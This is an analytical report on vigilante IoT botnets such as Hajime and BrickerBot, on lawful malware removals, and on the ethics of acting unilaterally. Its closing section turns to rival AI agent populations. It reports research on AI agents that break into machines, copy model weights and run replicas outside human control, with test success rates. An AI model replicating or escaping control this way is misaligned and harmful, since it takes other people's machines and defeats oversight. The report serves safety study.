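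To show that Hajime reduced Mirai, researchers would need to follow the same devices through several restarts and record which malware ran on them each time. Hajime's keys can't identify a device across restarts on their own because they change each time. Combining them with Mirai's scanning fingerprint might work in networks where devices rarely change address.

Researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without Hajime. They could use its updates to test this, because its author added exploits for different processors on different dates. On January 11, 2017, for example, Hajime began spreading widely with the router exploit, which ran only on hosts with MIPS processors, a type common in home routers. The exploit infected vulnerable routers that Mirai variants had been attacking since November. If Hajime was displacing Mirai, Mirai infections should have fallen faster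 on those routers than on cameras and recorders that the exploit couldn't reach. Researchers would have to separate this effect from that of providers' repairs to the same routers. Herwig and colleagues compared how active the two botnets were but didn't attempt such a test.

Fewer Mirai hosts wouldn't necessarily mean smaller attacks, since a few devices with fast connections can send more traffic than many slow ones. A test of whether Hajime benefited the rest of the internet would also have to measure the traffic in Mirai's attacks.

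## BrickerBot and the destruction of insecure devices

Hajime left its hosts working, so each restart exposed them to other malware again. BrickerBot's author kept devices out of botnets by destroying the devices' software, which also left their owners unable to use them. Researchers recorded in detail how BrickerBot damaged devices, but most information about how many it disabled comes from its author, who had reason to exaggerate.

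### What Radware recorded

Radware, which gave BrickerBot its name, first saw it on March 20, 2017, when two versions began attacking the company's honeypots within an hour of each other. Radware's *“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) reports 1,895 attempts by the first version in four days and more than 333 by the second. The first version attacked from a small number of devices around the world, mostly Ubiquiti wireless equipment running outdated software. The second attacked through Tor, a network that conceals its users' addresses.

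Both versions of BrickerBot guessed factory passwords over Telnet, as Mirai does. They then wrote random data over the device's storage, deleted its files and changed settings to cut its internet connection. Trend Micro's *BrickerBot Malware Emerges, Permanently Bricks IoT Devices* confirmed the use of factory passwords and the overwriting of storage from the company's own data.

Radware also tested the attack on a real security camera of a model that Mirai can infect. According to Radware's *BrickerBot*, the camera lost its connection, stopped responding after a restart, and still did not work after a factory reset.

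All 1,895 attempts hit decoys that didn't carry out the commands, so they destroyed nothing. They show that somebody was attacking devices this way, and the camera shows that the attack could work. Neither indicates how many devices BrickerBot disabled.

BrickerBot's author had to attack from hosts that still worked, because the devices it disabled couldn't infect others as a worm's victims do. In his retirement statement, *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), he wrote that he had taken over and secured hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to internet providers, which gave him an "endless supply" of hosts to attack from. If so, his campaign against botnets depended on a botnet about as large as Mirai was in its first two months.

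### What the author claimed

BrickerBot's author called himself Janit0r on Hack Forums, a hackers' discussion site. On December 10, 2017, he published a statement and part of the malware's code. He wrote that he had started cleaning up internet providers' networks in 2015 without destroying anything. He turned to sabotage in November 2016 because of a flaw that let anyone on the internet send commands to certain home routers.

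In April 2017 Janit0r told the news site Bleeping Computer that bricking was only a "plan B" for devices he probably couldn't secure. Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* summarises the interview, in which he said BrickerBot had 84 routines for securing devices. He put the number of disabled devices at about 200,000 by January and more than two million by late April, according to Silicon UK. Radware couldn't verify these numbers. By December he was claiming more than 10 million.

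His timeline accounts for only a small part of the increase after April. It gives figures for only two later operations: a few hundred thousand modems disabled in India in July, and over a million video recorders and cameras, mainly Hikvision and Dahua models, disabled in three weeks from mid-September. More than six million other devices would have to come from operations for which he gave no figures.

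### What the published code shows

The code confirms that BrickerBot could seriously damage many kinds of device. LevelBlue's *BrickerBot mod_plaintext Analysis*, written about a week after the statement, found separate sets of commands for different models. The targets included office printers, network switches and firewalls as well as home routers and cameras.

Janit0r had boasted that the code contained zero-days, flaws still unknown to the makers. LevelBlue found only one, and it worked only for an attacker who already had the device's password. Most of the code tries factory passwords. The blogger nyoshimizu, who rewrote the deliberately scrambled program in readable form, estimated that this part makes up 60–70% of its lines.

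LevelBlue considered the figure of 10 million an exaggeration. BrickerBot couldn't brick many of its targets, so it restarted them, shut them down, changed their settings or restored their factory defaults. Owners could often get these devices working again, and BrickerBot would probably then attack them a second time. Ten million successful attacks might therefore represent far fewer devices, many of them still in use.

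A factory reset can undo an owner's repair because it normally restores the default password. If the device can still connect afterwards, any botnet that uses that password can infect it.

The code only partly supports the claim that BrickerBot tried to secure devices first. It contains commands that turn off services or replace the password with a random one, which would lock out botnets, but also the owner until a reset. However, LevelBlue describes the part that attacks devices' web pages as resetting or reconfiguring a device when it couldn't brick it, which is roughly the reverse of the order Janit0r described. The securing routines may have been in a separate SSH attack program that he called too dangerous to publish.

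Other features fit a protective motive better. The code can rename a device or change its login message to announce that it was hacked and that its password was unsafe. It also runs a decoy Telnet login and targets any device that tries to use it. A camera that tries to log in to a stranger's router is probably infected, so the decoy helped BrickerBot find active botnet hosts. To attack those infected with Mirai, it would still have needed a way past Mirai's lockout.

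Researchers looked for traces of BrickerBot in Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. LevelBlue found the author's statement on a few thousand devices. On July 26, 2018, nyoshimizu found 43,680 devices whose names contained a warning that someone had hacked the router. Three weeks later, nyoshimizu found 21,091. The wording didn't exactly match the published code, so another person may have left those warnings. Shodan can list only devices that are still online, so it can't show how many BrickerBot had destroyed.

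The program Janit0r published can't run as it stands because parts are missing, but LevelBlue warned that botnet operators could copy its attack methods. By publishing it, he gave them many ways to break into the devices he said he wanted to keep from them.

### Outages linked to the campaign

Janit0r claimed a role in outages on several continents, beginning with Deutsche Telekom's in November 2016. He wrote that his first, hastily made attack only deleted the setting that told the routers how to reach the internet. He may have attacked some of those routers, but a Mirai variant was certainly attacking them at the time, and a bug in that variant is enough to explain the outage.

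He described an incident at the Canadian provider Rogers in late January 2017 as his first large takedown of a provider's equipment. By his account, the modem supplier Hitron had sent out new software that let anyone who connected to port 2323 control the modem without a password. Mirai botnets soon found the opening, and many modems were bricked. He gave no count, and the attribution to BrickerBot rests on his word.

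The evidence is better for Sierra Tel, a small provider in rural California whose customers lost internet and telephone service that April. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* reports the company's explanation that attackers entered one model of Zyxel modem through an open port and restored its factory settings, which left it unable to log in to the network.

Janit0r confirmed that BrickerBot was active on Sierra Tel's network when the trouble began. He said other malware had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the problems, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*. BrickerBot's published code can restore factory settings, so it was probably involved, but its share of the damage is unclear.

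Sierra Tel's customers queued at its offices to hand in their modems. Staff installed fresh software on them and gave them back, while technicians worked around the clock. The company used up its stock of 1,500 new modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer could at first supply only 100. The repairs took nearly two weeks. The burden fell on the company and its customers, although neither had written the modem's software.

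In late July 2017, modems stopped connecting at two state-owned Indian providers, BSNL and MTNL. Estimates of the damage vary widely. Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017) reports a figure of nearly 2,000 modems from BSNL's chairman, but he gave it on July 27, before the attacks had ended. Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* gives about 60,000 modems at BSNL and 10,000 affected customers at MTNL. Janit0r claimed a few hundred thousand modems across both providers.

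To restore service, customers had to reset their modems and re-enter the connection settings, often with help over the phone. The providers replaced modems that still failed. Some modems failed again soon after they came back online.

Janit0r told Bleeping Computer during the outage that he was responsible. In his December statement he explained that he had feared people would blame China, whose relations with India were tense at the time. The providers named no attacker. His claim is plausible because he made it promptly and identified a weakness that the providers then closed, after which the attacks subsided. But Bose also reports that infected modems sent users to advertising and pornographic sites. That would make more sense for someone trying to make money than for someone trying to disable the modems, so other malware was probably involved too.

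Janit0r also said that he attacked Latin American networks in August, and that a few million customers of the Venezuelan mobile operator Movilnet lost service. If BrickerBot caused the outage, it cut off people who may never have owned an insecure device, because disabling one piece of an operator's equipment can disconnect many customers. An attacker scanning the internet can't reliably tell what a device is for. After disabling some cameras, Janit0r noticed passwords suggesting that some of them belonged to airports, and he concluded that he needed better ways to recognise risky targets.

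### How bricking differs from lockout

Bricking outlasts a restart, unlike a lockout held in memory, and somebody usually has to repair the device by hand or buy a new one. Mistakes therefore do much more harm. If Hajime blocks a port that the owner needs, a restart restores it, but a restart won't restore a camera whose software BrickerBot has overwritten, even if that camera was never going to join a botnet.

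Bricking a device takes it from every botnet operator instead of giving it to one. This could have commercial uses. Before Janit0r explained himself, Radware's researcher considered whether someone selling DDoS attacks was destroying the devices that competitors relied on.

Owners of destroyed devices often had no way to secure them. Trend Micro points out that many IoT devices have passwords nobody can change and services nobody can turn off. In India, BSNL told customers to change their passwords, but Loeb (2017), writing for IBM, cited a newspaper report that modems remained vulnerable even after being reset and given new passwords. Janit0r, who aimed his attack at the providers' negligence, agreed that the customers who lost their connections could do little. The providers had left their remote-management port, 7547, open to the whole internet.

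### Whether bricking made providers and manufacturers act

A botnet's attacks mostly hurt other people, so providers and manufacturers have little reason to secure the devices they supply. Bricking gives them a reason, because customers demand working replacements. Janit0r hoped to use this pressure, and the Indian outage is the best evidence that it can work. Loeb reports that both providers restricted access to port 7547 within days. Bose reports that customers also found BSNL had blocked Telnet and SSH across the country.

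The providers could have closed port 7547 much earlier. Mirai had used it against Deutsche Telekom eight months before, and the US government had warned of BrickerBot in April. The outage seems to have prompted them to filter the port when the warnings had not. Filtering in the provider's network was also better than Hajime's lockout, because it stayed in force when a modem restarted.

BSNL's larger security programme is weaker evidence. Indian Infrastructure's *Networks of state-run operators witness malware attacks* (2017) reported on August 12 that the company was spending 1 billion rupees to secure its broadband network. BSNL had already completed the first half, so it had probably planned the work before the modems failed.

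Janit0r wrote that other providers did not respond, and that BSNL itself, Telkom in South Africa and PLDT in the Philippines had suffered months of sabotage without fully fixing the problem. BSNL's quick action in July may therefore have had more to do with newspaper headlines than with the cost of broken modems. He also complained that providers usually blamed outages on power surges or faulty updates, explanations that would give customers no reason to demand better security.

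The evidence for manufacturers is even thinner. Janit0r wrote that a huge number of Hikvision and Dahua devices finally received updates after his attacks that autumn, but he gave no figures. The security patches had been out for months, so any effect was on the people who maintained the devices. Bricking can even bring a manufacturer more business. After the attack on its customers' modems, Sierra Tel tried to buy 2,000 more from the same manufacturer.

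By the time he retired, Janit0r had begun to doubt BrickerBot's effect on public opinion. Researchers kept warning of dangerous new botnets that then did little harm, which he attributed to BrickerBot. According to SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations*, he worried that people would stop taking the threat seriously. If BrickerBot was as effective as he believed, it had removed some of the pressure he wanted to create.

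### Whether bricking reduced botnet attacks

In his statement, Janit0r supported his claim of success by quoting reports of declining DDoS attacks. The network company Akamai saw 89% fewer attacks above 100 gigabits per second in the first quarter of 2017 than a year earlier. In the second quarter it saw none, for the first time in three years. Verisign, which also defends customers against DDoS attacks, reported a 55% drop in attacks from the first quarter to the second.

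These declines are evidence that large attacks became rarer, but their timing doesn't match BrickerBot's activity especially well. Akamai's 89% drop is from early 2016, several months before Mirai existed, to early 2017, so it doesn't show how far attacks fell from Mirai's peak. Most of Mirai's decline also came before March, when Janit0r greatly expanded his own botnet. In the third quarter, when he claimed the attacks in India and Latin America and the first attacks on Hikvision and Dahua devices, Akamai's total rose by 8%.

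The security company F5 examined Janit0r's claims with some sympathy, because its own data had shown a lull in attacks on IoT devices. In August 2017 its researchers had suggested that vigilante malware such as BrickerBot or Hajime might be responsible. Janit0r later teased them for not drawing a firmer conclusion. F5's Justin Shattuck replied that they could not responsibly do more than speculate without more data, and asked to see the project's records. He added that the effort would be useless if owners replaced a bricked device with an equally insecure one.

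Shattuck called 10 million devices barely a blip beside the 8.4 billion IoT devices that the research firm Gartner expected to be in use that year. That comparison understates the figure's significance, since most of the 8.4 billion were never open to these attacks. Mirai had caused enormous disruption with 600,000 hosts. If BrickerBot had permanently destroyed 10 million devices that botnets could otherwise have used, it should have had a large effect.

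Infections continued, however. A new Mirai variant called Satori grew quickly in late 2017 by exploiting a single new flaw, as Janit0r acknowledged. In early 2018, weeks after he retired, Griffioen and Doerr found more than 200,000 hosts running Mirai variants over six weeks, so there were still plenty of devices to infect. Mertens was still seeing hundreds of Mirai requests a day on his honeypot in 2023 (*Overview of a Mirai Payload Generator*). Bricking was unlikely to suppress infections for long anyway, because new insecure devices refill the pool once it stops.

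Even a clear fall in infections during 2017 would not prove that BrickerBot had caused it. Providers were repairing routers and filtering ports in the same months, and Hajime was occupying some of the same devices. Botnet operators may also have switched from Telnet to other methods of attack, which would look like a lull to anyone monitoring Telnet.

Because BrickerBot had different commands for different models, a better test would compare infections on models it could destroy with those on similar models it could only restart. If bricking mattered, infections should have fallen further on the models it could destroy, especially in networks where the provider had changed nothing. Janit0r said he had more than 95 gigabytes of logs from devices and providers' networks, which could have helped with this comparison. BrickerBot may have contributed to the decline in attacks, but without such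 a comparison, the size of its contribution is unknown.

### Silex and the Windstream routers

Later attackers bricked devices with no known protective aim. Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at Akamai, discovered Silex in 2019. The malware logged in with factory passwords, destroyed the device's storage, removed its firewall rules and network settings, and then halted the device, according to TechWarm's *New Silex Malware Is Bricking IoT Devices Across the Globe*. To the owner, this looked like a hardware fault. An owner who simply buys another cheap camera learns nothing about security from the loss, whatever the attacker intended. TechWarm also repeats Janit0r's figure of 10 million as established fact.

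A much larger attack hit the US internet provider Windstream in late October 2023. Within three days about half of its customers lost their connections, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed*. Resetting the routers didn't work, so Windstream had to replace them. The company served mostly rural areas in 18 states, and tens of thousands of its customers were businesses.

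Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, traced the damage to malware called Chalubo. CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024) explains that scripts run by Chalubo permanently overwrote the routers' built-in software. The attack hit about 600,000 routers, more than eight times Bose's combined figure for the two Indian providers.

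The evidence of destruction is also much stronger for this attack than for BrickerBot. The attack was confined to one provider's network, and the researchers found a significant drop in the number of devices of the affected models during the outage. Nobody has a comparable count for the devices that Janit0r said he had disabled.

The only similar attack CircleID mentions is AcidRain, which disabled the satellite company Viasat's modems in 2022 during the war in Ukraine. No one is known to have claimed or explained the Windstream attack, and the company said little. An attacker who wanted to keep routers out of botnets would have had little reason to stop at one provider's network, so a grudge, extortion or a test of a weapon seems more likely, though there is no direct evidence for any of them.

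## Arguments for and against defending other people's devices without permission

The people behind Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot all broke into devices they didn't own and said they were protecting the public. Whether such break-ins can be justified depends largely on what they changed and whether anyone with legal authority would have acted instead.

### The case for acting

Owners rarely notice an infection. In 2024 the FBI began removing PlugX, a spying program, from US computers. Security companies had already published reports about PlugX, but the Justice Department said owners of infected computers typically didn't know they had it.

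Manufacturers don't bear the losses from the attacks, and even one that wants to help may not succeed. After Mirai's attacks, the Chinese company Xiongmai planned to recall 4.3 million cameras from the US market. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* points out that owners had no incentive to return a camera that still worked.

The operators of the websites and networks that botnets attack suffer the harm but can't fix the infected devices, so a vigilante can claim to act in defense of others. If a neighbor's parked car starts rolling toward a crowd, most people would think it right to get in and pull the handbrake without asking.

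Lawful help can also take a long time. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that one version of the PlugX malware contacted for orders. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reported contacts from 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day. The researchers worked out how to make the malware delete itself, but they worried about legal challenges, according to The Record, and left the decision to governments. The FBI got its first warrant in August 2024, eleven months after the takeover, whereas a vigilante could have sent the command as soon as it was ready.

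Waiting was also risky, because anyone else who gained control of that address, or of the traffic to it, could have sent the infected computers any command. Aimé and Meslay cited an address takeover that cost $7 as an example of how easily someone can revive a "dead" botnet.

### The case against

Someone who breaks into a device over the internet can't see the consequences as clearly as a passer-by who pulls the handbrake on a car rolling towards a crowd. The intruder sees a login prompt and perhaps a model name, but the same model of recorder might be in a corner shop or a hospital, and a modem might carry a factory's alarms or a household's emergency calls. BrickerBot's author found out only afterwards that some of the cameras he had disabled probably belonged to airports. Careful testing reduces the risk of breaking a device, but it doesn't reveal what the device is used for.

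The device's owner hasn't consented to the intrusion. A vigilante may reply that a botnet operator has already taken control without the owner's consent. That is a fair answer for infected devices, but protective malware also enters devices that nobody has attacked yet. It can also disable functions that the botnet left working. For example, a camera infected with Mirai still records, and its owner may prefer that to a secure camera that no longer does.

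An anonymous vigilante can't be held to account. Sierra Tel's customers, for example, had nobody to ask for compensation or for a list of what had changed on their modems. Defenders of vigilantes can blame the law for the secrecy, since anyone who came forward would risk prison, but that still leaves owners without recourse.

A vigilante who keeps access to thousands of devices creates a back door that someone else may take over. Wifatch and Hajime each depended on their authors keeping one secret key safe. A program that fixes the device and then deletes itself avoids this danger, but only where a lasting fix exists.

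Vigilantes also make investigations harder, because their scans and break-ins look like those of criminals. F5 argued in Dark Reading that BrickerBot undermined the work of ethical researchers, and F5 couldn't tell whether vigilantes had caused the lull it saw in 2017. Malware that overwrites a device's storage may also destroy evidence of who had infected it before.

### Lockout, patching and bricking

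Lockout is the easiest of these to excuse, because a restart normally undoes it. But maintaining it uses the owner's hardware and connection for as long as the campaign lasts. An emergency might justify this for an hour, but years of it would be much harder to justify, especially if the lockout also blocks the provider's repairs.

Patching can serve the owner as well as everyone else. Most owners would probably agree to a working security update if asked, and the vigilante has no reason to stay once it is installed. But Welchia's patching went badly, and many IoT devices have no patch to install. Asking first would remove much of the objection, but Bonacina and colleagues' simulations suggest that a worm trying to stop a botnet from growing can't wait long for an answer.

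Bricking destroys the owner's device to protect strangers, so it can't be defended as a favor to the owner. It might still be right if the expected harm to others were large and nothing milder would work. But internet providers can usually filter the vulnerable port or disconnect an infected customer, and both steps are reversible. The best argument for bricking is that some providers, like BSNL, don't take these steps until something breaks, but then customers lose their devices because of their providers' neglect.

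### Computer misuse law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by sending it a program or command. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This definition plainly covers bricking, and probably covers lockout too, since closing a port makes a service unavailable.

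The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data while knowing you have no permission, even if you change nothing. A separate offence covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. Since 2015, the maximum sentence has been life imprisonment where an unauthorized act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious harm to human welfare or national security.

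Good intent isn't a defence under either statute. Liability depends on whether the person had permission and meant to do the act, and wanting to protect the internet doesn't count as permission. Good intent may still affect the sentence or the decision to prosecute. Under Justice Department policy since 2022, US federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which can include correcting a flaw, if the researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm. But the policy gives defendants no rights in court, and releasing a worm onto thousands of strangers' devices probably wouldn't qualify. According to the F5 article, proposed exemptions for researchers in US copyright law also wouldn't protect anyone who attacks equipment they don't own.

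Nobody has publicly identified the author of Hajime or BrickerBot, so no court has ruled on what they did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning vigilante has a reason to hesitate, because many other people could do the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can act alone for the common good. Each member estimates the value of the action, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group, so a harmful action goes ahead if even one person wrongly thinks it beneficial.

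*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts with auctions, where the same thing happens. The winner valued the item more highly than any other bidder, and so has quite possibly paid too much.

Suppose that bricking a certain model of router would do more harm than good, and that N people are able to do it. If each of them wrongly decides to go ahead with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does so is

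P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 people each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to brick the routers, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 people, it is over 99%.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the chance that a person mistakes a harmful action for a good one from how bad the action is and how much people's estimates vary. If the true value is −1 and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of making this mistake. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

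These figures assume that people err independently. If all 20 people had read the same misleading report, they would tend to make the same decision, and the chance that at least one acted would be closer to 5%. Vigilantes read the same security blogs, so 64% may be too high for a real group of 20. But probably far more than 20 people are able to act, and that number rises whenever someone publishes attack code, as the creators of Mirai and BrickerBot both did.

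Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more often. Their suggested methods include sharing evidence and reasoning with the others and requiring a larger expected benefit before acting. In their example, a sole decision-maker should act if the estimated value is above 0, but each of four people should act only if it is above 1. This is hard for a vigilante, who doesn't know how many others are considering the same thing.

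A simpler method is to let a law, a vote or a chosen person decide, and to "comply in action, defy in thought" if you disagree with the result. A vote among those able to act might be biased, because people who thought the action wrong may never have acquired the means to do it. Skilled programmers who chose not to build a botnet would have no vote, and neither would the devices' owners. A court order avoids relying on the judgment of the most eager programmer, though the judge can still be wrong.

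### Limits of the curse

The calculation assumes that the action is harmful, so it can't show that a particular intervention is harmful. If an action is beneficial, it is good that many people can take it, because at least one of them probably will.

Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is also milder when someone can reverse the action, but it doesn't disappear, since people waste effort on undoing mistakes and may keep reversing each other's changes. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against bricking than against a lockout that ends with a restart. Even a reversible lockout can have permanent effects, though, such as when a customer can't call an ambulance while the modem is locked.

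The opposite mistake is possible if everyone waits for somebody else to act. Suppose an intervention would do good, but each of 20 people expects another to take the legal risk and so has only a 1% chance of acting. The chance that anyone acts is then 18%, and telling them all to be more cautious would lower it further. Computer misuse law already discourages people from acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle could do harm where such a bias is already strong.

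They also admit that history doesn't clearly support them, since much progress came from people who defied the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably wouldn't have. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their admission about history central to its case against them. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse mainly affects people who don't allow for it.

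An internet provider that resets a customer's router does less harm than a stranger who does the same, because the provider can answer the phone and send a replacement. Bostrom and colleagues set this difference aside by assuming that the action has the same value whoever carries it out. The unilateralist's curse is therefore not the only reason to leave the decision to someone with authority.

### How the authorized remedies compare

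Authorities have carried out many malware removals that resemble what vigilantes do. Since December 2016, a single US warrant has been able to cover damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, which makes it practical for the FBI to clean up a botnet. The table lists these removals alongside the unexplained shutdown of Mozi and a proposal for manufacturers.

| Remedy | Who approved it | Change to the device | Notice to owners | Reinfection |
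|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | European authorities, working with the FBI | Cut off from the botnet, malware later removed | Partly, through lookup services for affected email addresses | Operators rebuilt the botnet from November 2021 |
| KV-botnet, 2023 | US court | Malware deleted, control traffic blocked until a restart | Afterwards, directly or through providers | Operators tried to retake devices within days |
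| PlugX, 2024–2025 | US court; elsewhere, national authorities under French supervision | Malware deleted | In the US, afterwards through providers | Possible from infected USB drives; no known rate |
| Operation Masquerade, 2026 | US court | Settings repaired, way in closed | Afterwards, through providers | No known rate |
| Mozi, 2023 | Unknown | Malware replaced, ports closed | None known | About 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025 |
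| Manufacturer's program, proposed 2017 | Manufacturer, sometimes with the owner | Ports closed, program reinstalled after restarts | Owner takes part if the device is already infected | None in a test on one recorder |

### Removals by the FBI and its partners

Emotet was a Windows botnet that installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021, European police took over its servers and used its update system to send infected computers a file that cut them off from the operators. The file didn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

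The KV-botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide their attacks. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* says the FBI tested its commands on the relevant models first and didn't affect the routers' normal functions. As with Hajime, restarting a router removed the protection and left the router open to reinfection.

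The operators fought back from December 8 to 11, 2023, days after a judge signed the first warrant, when their server contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* found that 630 of these devices had contact with the server on more than one day, and calls this a reinfection rate of 20.69%. But the count covers devices worldwide, while the FBI cleaned only routers in the United States, so it doesn't show how many of the cleaned routers were reinfected. Lumen, the network company that owns Black Lotus Labs, also blocked traffic to the operators' servers. By the end of January 2024, this part of the botnet was inactive.

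The hackers used another part, called JDY, to scan for targets. It had shrunk from about 1,500 devices to 650. The FBI had apparently not cleaned it. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that by 2026 JDY had more than 1,500 devices again and had spread from two Cisco models to equipment from several other manufacturers.

Caution made the removal of PlugX less complete. Sekoia had found two methods. One sent the malware a command to delete itself, and the other ran new code that could also clean any USB drive plugged into the computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mostly used the first method, which was simpler and less intrusive. This version of PlugX spreads on USB drives, so an uncleaned drive could infect the computer again.

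Each country decided whether to clean its own computers. Of the 22 that expressed interest, ten went ahead under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor and French police, and sent the command to 5,539 addresses. The FBI cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks under nine US warrants. Addresses and computers aren't the same thing, but both figures are small compared with the 90,000 or more addresses that had contacted Sekoia's server each day, so respecting national borders left most of the infected machines uncleaned.

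In April 2026 the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted TP-Link routers that a Russian military intelligence unit had hacked. The unit had changed the routers' DNS settings, which determine where a device looks up website addresses, to send selected victims to fake login pages and steal their passwords. According to the Justice Department, the FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, restored the internet providers' DNS settings and blocked the hackers' original way in. Owners can undo the FBI's changes from the router's settings page or with a factory reset.

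The Justice Department had announced a similar operation in 2024 against hundreds of routers controlled by the same unit. Removing the malware took those routers from the hackers, who then found others.

The FBI didn't ask owners first in these cases. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports that this was because the hackers might have adapted if they had known. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* says the router owners had no prior knowledge either. The KV operators' quick response suggests the concern was reasonable. A court order therefore substitutes a judge's decision for the owner's consent, and the owner afterwards gets notice from an agency that can be named and sued.

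Authorities can avoid the consent problem by seizing servers and leaving the devices alone, as they did with Aisuru and Kimwolf in March 2026. Only 9% of Aisuru's known control addresses stayed active afterward, but within four months its infrastructure had grown to more than twice its earlier size, according to Censys.

### The shutdown of Mozi

In August 2023 Mozi's activity collapsed, first in India on August 8 and then in China on August 16. An update caused the collapse, according to WeLiveSecurity, the research site of the security company ESET. The update stopped and replaced the original malware, turned off remote-login services and blocked several ports. Whoever sent it had signed it with the correct private key.

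ESET's researchers suggested that Mozi's creators sent the update, either by choice or because Chinese police made them. Police involvement is plausible because authorities had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021. If the police were involved, they had devices changed in India, where they had no authority, a week before those in China. No one has claimed responsibility or told the owners what changed.

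The update was a more durable lockout than Hajime's. An ESET researcher told Dark Reading (*Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*) that the update survived restarts the same way Mozi did but had none of Mozi's networking functions, so nobody could use it to send commands to the device.

Even so, Mozi either returned or never fully disappeared. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in 2022. The malware had no new versions or instructions, so the botnet was apparently spreading without anyone controlling it. In one Pakistani provider's network, the number of attacking addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 that autumn, perhaps because somebody had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices.

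The update didn't shrink the host pool for long, though it may have protected every device it reached, since the hosts in 2025 could be devices that it missed or that came online later. Mohammed and colleagues also warn that the original operators could still take control of the remaining hosts. They suggest filling the hosts' contact lists with false addresses so that the hosts can't find one another. This would interfere with the malware without changing the device's own settings.

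### A program run by the manufacturer

A manufacturer knows its own products better than a vigilante or the FBI does. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* proposes a "white" Mirai, a protective program without Mirai's attack and scanning functions. It checks that the device is one of the manufacturer's own models, removes Mirai and closes the ports Mirai uses.

If Mirai already holds the device, the owner has to help:

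1. The owner and the manufacturer agree on a time.
2. The owner visits the manufacturer's web page, which shows the manufacturer roughly where to look for the device, and then restarts it.
3. The manufacturer's server finds the device and installs the program before Mirai returns.

In a test on a Dahua recorder, installation took about 10 seconds. A separate, earlier experiment found that Mirai needed about 98 seconds to infect a newly connected device, so the manufacturer should usually be able to install its program first. The program then reports to the server every minute. If it misses a report, the server looks for the device and reinstalls the program, which handles restarts better than a lockout that nobody maintains.

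Closing port 80 on the recorder also shuts down its settings page, so the owner loses access to it. The owner takes part only if the device is already infected. The manufacturer would scan for clean devices and install the program on them without asking anyone. A company that has sold a camera doesn't normally keep the right to break into it, though the proposal treats the manufacturer's agreement as an alternative to the owner's. According to the proposal, the system would also need a law that allows it. A manufacturer could instead ask for permission when it sells the device, but it might as well build in automatic updates at that point.

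## What the evidence implies for rival populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing and carrying out steps itself, such as running commands on a computer. An agent population consists of many running copies of an agent that obtain computing resources without effective human control. Every copy needs a host machine, so two populations could compete for the same machines, as rival botnets do.

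Nobody has publicly documented a contest between rival populations of AI agents, or even one population that sustains itself outside a laboratory. By June 2026 the Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a small website that follows reported cases, had found no agents that lasted in the wild or obtained new infrastructure on their own. Any forecast therefore has to combine the history of botnets with laboratory tests of agents.

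### How close agents are to copying themselves

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a rogue replication threat model in which agents outside human control acquire resources and use them to run more copies. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. It still gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adaptation.

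The UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven models in 2025 on RepliBench, a set of tasks an agent would need to complete to replicate. The best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves on it and keep their access.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research had agents break into vulnerable machines, copy over a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and start a working replica. Euronews (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both were copying Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than their own weights.

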